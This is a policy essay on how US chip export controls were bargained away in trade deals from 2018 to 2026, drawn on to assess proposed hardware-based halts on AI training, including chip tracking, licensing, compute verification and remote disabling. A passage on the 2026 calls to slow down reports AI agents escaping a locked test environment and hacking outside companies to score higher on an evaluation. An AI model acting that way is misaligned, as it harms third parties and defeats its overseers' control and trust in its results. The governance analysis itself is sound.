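# Lessons from bargained chip export controls for designing hardware-based halts on AI

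## Chip controls and AI halts: what the reader needs to know

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and its Blackwell line, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a government licence before shipping the most powerful of these chips to China, arguing that they could strengthen China's armed forces. In 2025, during trade talks and lobbying by the companies that sell the chips, the US government began to loosen and suspend those controls and to charge for permission to export.

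A halt on AI is a binding stop on specified AI development, above all on large training runs, for a set time or until set conditions are met. No government has ordered one. But people who have studied how to enforce a halt mostly propose controlling the same goods as chip export controls do, with similar powers. They would track chips, license their use, verify what the chips compute and, if necessary, switch them off. The US record on chip controls is therefore some of the best evidence available on how a halt would fare once governments and companies started asking for exceptions.

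### Why chips are a point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used or available, and people in the field measure it in chips or in individual arithmetic operations. Anyone who has data and algorithms can copy them at almost no cost because they are information, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count when they cross borders.

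Very few companies make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply most of the special memory that sits beside the processor. A government that can influence any of these companies can influence much of the world's supply. China is building its own supply chain around Huawei's designs and the manufacturer SMIC, and the US government has far less influence over it.

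A large training run also takes many chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for training R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI training in 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At that lower rate, training R1 would take about 250 years on one H100 and three months on a thousand. A few machines are therefore too slow to train such a model, and running a thousand or more chips for months requires a building, a power supply and tens of millions of dollars.

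*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than looking for data centres. A secret data centre may be hard to spot, and new methods of distributed training let many separate sites work as one. These methods also make chips harder to monitor, because inspectors have to watch fairly small sites if several with 5,000 chips each can share a forbidden training run. Algorithms also keep improving, so a given number of chips can train a more capable model every year. Chips are a good point of control for now, but controlling them will become less effective the longer governments wait.

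### How the US controls work

The legal basis for US chip export controls is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. It authorises the executive branch to control exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers these controls.

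BIS publishes a list of controlled items with technical thresholds. A chip whose performance exceeds the threshold needs an export licence, which is government permission to send it abroad, if it is going to China or certain other countries. BIS also restricts sales to particular buyers. Its Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals, and an exporter needs a licence to send them even ordinary American goods. Huawei has been on it since 2019. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least 50 percent owned by companies on the list, a change known as the Affiliates Rule. The agency also claims authority over many foreign-made chips if their makers used American software or machinery, so its rules can apply to a factory in Taiwan.

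Exporters who need a licence may still be able to sell, depending on the policy officials apply to their applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a special reason to grant the licence. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. The choice of policy can decide whether a trade worth billions of dollars exists.

On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved one class of chips from the first policy to the second. Its notice, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), covers the Nvidia H200, AMD's MI325X and similar products. An applicant must show that the exports will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer has compliance procedures, including customer screening, and that an independent laboratory in the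 United States has tested the product. President Trump had announced five weeks before the change that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Congress did not vote on the change, and the rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register.

The Export Control Reform Act deliberately lets the Bureau of Industry and Security change export rules quickly. It exempts the bureau from the notice-and-comment procedure that most federal agencies must follow, because a security agency may have to close a loophole before buyers exploit it. The exemption also allows a president to create a loophole overnight.

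### The four parts of a hardware-based halt

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, is among the most detailed descriptions of a halt. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough that R1 exceeds it, as does OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to become dangerous, and they think setting the ceiling too high would be a much worse mistake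 than setting it too low. The draft also restricts some AI research, because better algorithms could let developers build dangerous AI while staying under any such ceiling.

A government needs a halt mechanism to enforce limits like these. The mechanism has four parts: chip records, licences, checks and disabling functions.

**Locating the chips.** New chips can go on a register as they leave the factory. To find chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine supply records, mandatory reporting, power-consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers. Trusted servers can also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server. Scher and Thiergart note that the weak spot is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.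 A thief who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

The draft uses licensing to control who may use the chips. It bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the 10²² FLOP threshold and about four years to reach the 10²⁴ threshold. The cap is therefore the main constraint on small holders, and regulators can concentrate on the licensed sites.

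**Checking what chips compute.** Inspectors must be able to tell training from inference, which is the running of a finished model. In one method described by Scher and Thiergart, the operator logs every job, a verifier re-runs a sample of them, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Another method limits the speed of connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow external link can still answer users' questions but cannot usefully join a larger training run. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research, though physical inspection could often be used instead.

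The crude way to disable AI chips is to cut their power or take them away. A more precise method is an expiring licence, a signed permission that someone must renew at intervals to keep the chip from stopping or slowing. A secure processor beside the chip could enforce similar rules, such as which other chips it may exchange data with. The processor would sit inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Whoever signs the renewals is a keyholder, someone who must consent before a halt can begin, end or be loosened.

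An export licence restricts a chip once, at the border, and BIS has little control over the chip after that. The powers above would last as long as the chip does.

### The calls to slow down, and the case against them

Until the summer of 2026, this was mainly a subject for specialists. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

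A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wanted the option of one, because a company that slows down alone falls behind.

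By then, Anthropic had suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised similar concerns. Nolan describes the government as restricting and releasing models "with few rules or transparency". Export law gave the United States the nearest thing to a halt power that it has used so far.

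Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training runs or releases. Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait of 14 days and has delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

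Amodei still opposes a general halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and the world would lose its benefits. To address the worry about China, his essay relies partly on chip controls. He wants the United States to maintain its export controls, and he backs three bills, which Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names as MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. So even this moderate plan depends on chip controls staying in place.

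Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would halt development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors list export controls among the means of preventing superintelligence abroad. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but they will still face a president who has dismissed calls for regulation, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic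 CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Trump objects that AI is a race and the United States is ahead. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, in remarks quoted in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), while again rejecting what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. Casar acknowledged a narrower worry, shared by some in the industry, that a mandatory pause at home without an international deal hands the lead to others. Supporters of a halt largely accept this premise. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so their draft starts with both countries. The dispute is over whether such a deal is attainable, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

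Other critics object to the definitions in the Sanders-Casar bill. The bill also covers "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to help design weapons, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This is a good objection to a ban defined by what a system can do. A limit on the number of operations used in training avoids the problem because operations can be counted, but that number is only loosely related to how dangerous a system is.

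David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models cannot. A compute threshold would exempt many of those makers. Adapting a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion words or word-pieces of company text takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which is well under the draft's lower threshold if the rules count only the new training. The 16-chip cap would exempt far fewer, because a mid-sized firm with its own servers could easily exceed it.

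The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Scher and colleagues themselves acknowledge serious drawbacks to their proposed agreement. It would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some new opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

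Most of these arguments are about whether anyone should have the power to halt AI. Far fewer address how its holders would use it. They would be officials and heads of state who also want tariff cuts, mineral supplies, investment and the goodwill of large companies. BIS has long held a small version of this power, and since 2025 the US government has let restricted chips go to China in return for, among other things, a share of the sales revenue. This raises the question of whether the holders of a halt's four powers would reserve them for the danger they were meant for or trade them away.

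## Reconstruct the bargains: which controls were traded, and for what

The bargains of 2025 and 2026 have a precedent in the case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The US Commerce Department also held in reserve a seven-year denial order, which would forbid anyone to supply ZTE with goods covered by US export rules. The department activated the order on 16 April 2018 because ZTE had told officials that it had disciplined the employees involved but had paid them their full bonuses. ZTE could not make its products without American chips, and on 9 May it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

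Four days later President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, adding that the Commerce Department "has been instructed to get it done". The next day he linked ZTE's case to the larger trade deal the two countries were negotiating. According to press reports, China was offering to drop tariffs on American farm goods and to resume its review of a takeover by Qualcomm, one of ZTE's chip suppliers. The department announced a settlement on 7 June. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the department. On 13 July, 88 days after imposing the ban, the department lifted it but kept a new ten-year ban suspended, which it could activate if ZTE committed another violation.

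The United States got a good deal from ZTE but a poor one from China. On 6 July, a week before the ban ended, the two countries put tariffs on $34 billion of each other's goods, and China's list included soybeans. China never approved Qualcomm's planned takeover, which Qualcomm abandoned that month. The Senate had voted in June to restore the ban on ZTE, but congressional leaders removed the provision from the final defence act. That act included the Export Control Reform Act, which is the legal basis for today's chip controls.

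The ZTE deal is still easier to defend than the ones that followed. The ban punished one company for past conduct, and a fine with monitors could plausibly do the same. The controls at issue since 2025 are meant to keep technology from China's armed forces. Soybean purchases and mineral shipments may be worth having, but they don't serve that purpose.

### China's mineral leverage

In 2018 China could threaten tariffs and hold up mergers. By 2025 it had stronger leverage because it dominates the supply of minerals that American factories cannot quickly get elsewhere. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, go into the strong magnets in motors, missiles and disk drives. China reportedly makes more than 90 percent of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. It also produces 99 percent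 of primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in radar and some chips, and about 80 percent of natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

China used this position as a bargaining tool mostly by responding to American measures. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including samarium and dysprosium, which are used in heat-resistant magnets.

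The United States first traded a technology control for minerals in the summer of 2025. In late May the Commerce Department told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. American officials were complaining at the time that China was holding back rare-earth shipments. Delegations met in London in June, and China agreed to speed up its rare-earth export licences. The department withdrew the software restriction in early July, less than six weeks after imposing it.

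### The Affiliates Rule and the Busan deal

Until the Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American technology through a subsidiary that was not on the list. Under the rule, BIS extended the restrictions to subsidiaries in any country that were at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, counting indirect and combined stakes. The rule mattered for AI chips and for China because the list includes Huawei and many other Chinese technology companies, though it was not specific to either.

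Nobody knows exactly how many firms the rule covered, because BIS published no list and left exporters to work out who owned their customers. *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms* (2025), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, gives that number in its headline but only "thousands" in its text. The rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia at the end of September. On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers soon worried about running out of simple chips.

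China's main response came on 9 October, in four coordinated announcements. They required licences for more rare earths, for the equipment and know-how to process them, and for products made abroad that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese rare-earth technology. According to Morrison Foerster, the measures particularly restricted military, semiconductor and AI uses. Beijing was now claiming authority over foreign factories on much the same grounds that BIS uses to regulate chips made in Taiwan. Chinese officials blamed the 50 percent rule and other American restrictions introduced since the last round of trade talks. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 percent from 1 November.

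Trump and Xi settled the matter in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, a month after the Affiliates Rule took effect and three weeks after the rare-earth announcements. The United States agreed to:

- suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025;
- halve a 20 percent tariff that it had imposed over the fentanyl trade;
- extend certain exemptions from its older tariffs until November 2026.

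China agreed to suspend the October measures for a year. It also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026, cancelled retaliatory tariffs on a range of American farm goods, dropped or paused restrictions on dozens of American companies, and agreed to let chips leave the Nexperia plants again.

The two governments published no joint text, and their separate accounts differ on the point that mattered most to American manufacturers. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and called this "the de facto removal of controls". Squire Patton Boggs (2025), a law firm, listed these licences among the American gains. But Morrison Foerster pointed out that China's Commerce Ministry did not mention them, so it was unclear whether the April 2025 licensing system was still in place. The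 American concession was much easier to check because BIS published it in the Federal Register.

Heads of state had not usually bargained over export control rules. Morrison Foerster wrote that many observers thought using trade talks to revise the timetable of a published BIS rule broke with past practice, especially when the rule was not specific to China. Bloomberg Law's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the delay one of the administration's key concessions.

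### How one year became fourteen months

On paper, the BIS notice of November 2025 would automatically restore the rule in full on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. Officials would therefore have to act to extend the suspension but not to end it.

This default did not hold. On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's talks at the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027. Bessent said they had met to see whether they "could do a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent also said that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans, but complained that it was falling short on other farm goods. By then, the soybean purchases and the Affiliates Rule were part of the same arrangement.

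BIS put the decision into law six weeks later with *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a short notice that moved the end of the suspension from 9 November to 10 January. The bureau gave no reason and did not mention China, minerals or the truce. It relied on its exemption from public notice and comment, and said it had not considered the comments already received on the Affiliates Rule but would do so in a later rulemaking.

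On 9 November, the day the notice appeared, China extended its side of the bargain by two months. Export controls on 16 American entities stayed suspended (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026), as did trade and investment bans on another 11 (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026). Beijing also kept certain tariffs and port fees suspended. Washington kept its measures against China's shipping industry suspended too (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

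The Affiliates Rule was in force for 42 days, and by 10 January it will have been suspended for fourteen months. It could return then, and Squire Patton Boggs noted in 2025 that BIS could also restore it early by publishing a short notice if China failed to keep its commitments. But BIS could extend the suspension just as quickly, and the suspension now ends at the same time as China's own suspensions. If BIS lets the rule return, it must expect China's rare-earth controls to return too.

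### November 2026: a new rule before a summit

Relations were calm for about a week, until BIS announced a rule on 15 November 2026 covering remote access, in which a customer uses chips in another country over the internet. Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips had been renting them in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, as The Straits Times reported.

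The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. This BIS measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

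This rule is closer to a halt power than the older controls because it still applies after a chip is exported. An operator who already owns the chips needs a licence before switching them to Chinese customers above the threshold. The limit is still loose, since 760 H100s running at half their rated speed would reach the 10²⁴-operation ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues in about a month. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, as Wang (2026) notes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*. This gives companies and governments a reason to lobby him.

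### A divided administration

Trump left for Asia on 16 November and met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The timing seemed to fit a pattern. Trump often makes "punitive tech threats" or takes action against Beijing before such meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. But officials were already working on the rule by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, so they had not invented it for the meeting.

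Pressure from inside the government explains the timing at least as well. Journalists had reported that the Commerce Department ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a firm under investigation for smuggling, had made leniency politically riskier. Axios reported that Lutnick was the main obstacle to the new curbs and that Bessent had confronted him about the delay (cited in Raw Story, *Trump's cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown*, 2026). The administration disputes this. On 13 November, Bessent referred questions about Megaspeed to Lutnick's department, saying "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026).

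Two days later BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, published a press release about the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not normally announce that someone else wrote their rules. Whether or not the Axios report is true, Commerce officials wanted people to know that the rule was not theirs.

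China Money Network's account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis. She said that Beijing saw the divisions in Washington as a cause of the new curbs, and that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier officials before the next summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

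The summit left the chip dispute open. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but their first statements gave no starting date for tariff cuts on $30 billion of imports from each country. Trump appeared to want to keep the most advanced chips from China but let American companies go on selling older ones. The older chips include the H200, and the US government gets a share of the revenue from its sales. On 20 November, Bessent, whose department had helped write the new rule, reassured Beijing about the rule's limits. He said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

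### China holds its fire

China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, saying that the remote-access rule violated understandings between the two presidents. Beijing could have retaliated without announcing anything new, by letting the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony end as scheduled on 27 November.

On 24 November the ministry instead extended the suspension to 10 January, to match the truce. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, helping to meet a promise China had made at a summit in May. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told reporters that China was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted, and that it had "many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch if Washington's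 next chip move goes further", The Straits Times reported.

As of 25 November, the United States had tightened a control, China had objected, and neither side had visibly made a trade. This is the best evidence in the record that a chip control can survive a summit, but it is very recent. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January. Both dates fall after the truce expires. Trump could still soften the rule as part of a larger deal before most of the affected companies feel its full effect.

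### Was it a good trade?

Supporters of bargaining have a reasonable case. A control gives Beijing a reason to change its behaviour only if Washington might lift it. In Busan, suspending one helped the United States secure minerals it needs for weapons, cars and the chips themselves. The concession was modest. The companies on the Entity List stayed there, and the performance thresholds for AI chips remained in place. Only the listed companies' subsidiaries got relief, and those subsidiaries had been free to buy until six weeks earlier. The suspension was also reversible, at least in law.

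In return for giving up the Affiliates Rule, the United States mainly got relief from controls that China had imposed ten days after it. If the rule provoked those controls, Washington gave it up to solve a problem the rule had created. If China would have imposed them anyway, the rule gave Washington something useful to trade. The public record does not show which is true. Chinese officials cited the rule as a provocation, but the four coordinated announcements, which covered mines, equipment and foreign factories, seem to have taken more than ten days to prepare. China may well have had them ready and waited for an occasion to issue them.

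China's suspension of its older mineral controls is a clearer gain for the United States. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony dated from December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule cannot have caused it. But the United States also cut a tariff at Busan, and nobody outside the talks can say which concession was traded for which. China can restore the ban when the short suspension ends, and after 2025 it has good reason to think that the threat works. The Straits Times wrote that China's mineral controls "helped pressure Washington to back down".

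Several facts suggest that U.S. officials valued the rule, rather than having made it in order to trade it away. It closed a real gap in the Entity List, and it applied worldwide, which is an awkward design for a threat aimed at one country. BIS suspended the rule rather than repealing it. The Republican chairmen of four House committees also wrote to Lutnick asking for investigations of several specific companies, which Squire Patton Boggs took as a sign that Congress was still concerned about the unlisted affiliates of Chinese technology firms. The chairman who led the letter had not commented on the suspension itself when the law firm wrote.

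The timing suggests otherwise. BIS issued the rule a month before a planned meeting between the presidents, and the US president traded it at that meeting. Because the suspension notice included the words "absent a future extension", Squire Patton Boggs expected that the rule might remain a bargaining tool. A year later it did, and BIS extended the suspension without claiming that the danger from listed companies' subsidiaries had shrunk.

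The people who wrote the rule probably meant it, and the people who traded it probably thought minerals were worth more. That would be an ordinary disagreement within a government rather than a plan. It would also be more worrying for anyone designing a halt, because it would mean that sincere officials and a sound purpose did not protect the rule. When China's Commerce Ministry called the remote-access rule a breach of the presidents' understandings, it was treating new US chip controls as already covered by a trade truce.

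The table sets out the four American controls in order.

| Control | Who could suspend it | What China threatened or offered | Time to the concession | How long the concession lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial order against ZTE, April 2018 | Commerce Department, on the president's instruction | Reported offers on farm tariffs and a Qualcomm takeover | 88 days from ban to lifting | No end date, with a ten-year ban held in suspense |
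| Licences for chip-design software, May 2025 | Commerce Department, by letter to the companies | Slow rare-earth shipments, then an offer to speed them up | Less than six weeks | No end date |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | BIS, by notice, after a deal between the presidents | Rare-earth controls of 9 October, then an offer to suspend them | 31 days to the deal, 42 to the suspension | One year, then extended to 10 January 2027 |
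| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | BIS, by notice, though the Treasury and National Security Council directed the drafting | Unnamed countermeasures, with the mineral ban due to resume on 27 November | No concession by 25 November 2026 | Not applicable |

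## How licences came to be sold for a share of revenue

The United States made concessions on export controls to China in return for minerals and farm purchases. It also bargained with Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips to China and was willing to pay for permission.

The first deal concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier US export limits. The US government barred it anyway in April 2025, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) reported. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the ban, according to Computer Weekly. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

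In July the administration said it would license the H20 after all. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* describes this as part of a deal that Washington and Beijing had reached earlier in the year, so the licences were at first part of the trade truce. A month later, on 11 August, President Trump told reporters how he had answered a request from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to sell the chip: "I want you to pay us as a country something." Trump asked for 20 percent of the revenue and they settled on 15. AMD was to pay the same share on its MI308.

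BIS, which issues the licences, seems to have had little to do with the revenue-sharing arrangement. Some of its career staff, including lawyers, learned of it from the news, and one BIS official said the licences did not mention a payment. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Biden, said that as far as she knew, nobody had made such an arrangement before.

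### Did Nvidia ever pay the 15 percent?

At the end of August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent of revenue but had "not published a regulation codifying such requirement", Fortune (2025) reported. The company warned in a filing that any request for the money might expose it to lawsuits. Nvidia had licences by then but had not shipped any H20 chips under them, according to Capital Brief.

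Large orders never came, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call attributes the low sales to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. For the whole financial year to January 2026, Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports about $60 million of revenue under the August licences. A 15 percent share of that would be about $9 million. The company's account of the licences mentions no payment, and it is unclear whether the government collected anything.

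Two days after Trump's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked, "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*).

### Routing the H200 through the United States

Trump expanded the arrangement on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 performs nearly seven times as many operations a second as the H20. Trump said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others.

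This time the government wrote the deal down, in two documents issued a day apart. On 13 January 2026 BIS published its rule allowing case-by-case review of the H200. The next day Trump proclaimed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The rule does not address the charge, and the tariff does not single out China. They produce a payment only in combination:

1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Nvidia could ask to send them straight to China, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for exports from abroad, as the law firm Covington (2026) points out.
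2. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States, where an independent laboratory checks their specifications.
3. On arrival the chips owe the 25 percent tariff unless they are going to an exempt use. The exemptions cover large American data centres, startups, research, repairs, the public sector and more. Export to China is not on the list.
4. The chips leave for China under their licence.

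The tariff covers only two narrow bands of chip performance, set out in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The H200 falls in one and AMD's MI325X in the other.

Laboratory testing is an odd reason to route the chips through America. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), lets the laboratory test a representative sample of each batch. If testing were the only aim, Nvidia could fly a sample to America and send the rest directly from Taiwan. The laboratory may need the whole batch to pick an honest sample, but that does not explain why the chips should then be subject to a tariff.

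The rule's other conditions are more substantial. For each product, an exporter may send China at most half as much computing power as it has shipped to customers in the United States, so China can get no more than a third of the two countries' combined total. The exporter must also give the assurances about American supply and customer screening, describe how the Chinese buyer protects the building, and list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

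In February 2026 Nvidia had still not accepted the customer checks that the government wanted for sales to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). So the government was setting security conditions for the H200 licences as well as taking 25 percent of the revenue.

### Is the charge legal?

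Under section 4815(c) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. This seems to prohibit selling licences for a share of revenue. In *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026), Vivian Dong, a lawyer at the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that a percentage of sales is plainly such a fee, and that the government has only moved its collection from licensing to customs.

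The government would probably answer that customs officers are collecting a tariff under a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. On this view, the tariff is not charged "in connection with" a licence, because it might in principle fall on some chips imported for American use and would not fall on chips made in America and sold to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold* (2026) says that no court appears to have interpreted the fee ban, and that the words "in connection with" may be broad enough to cover a fee imposed under another statute.

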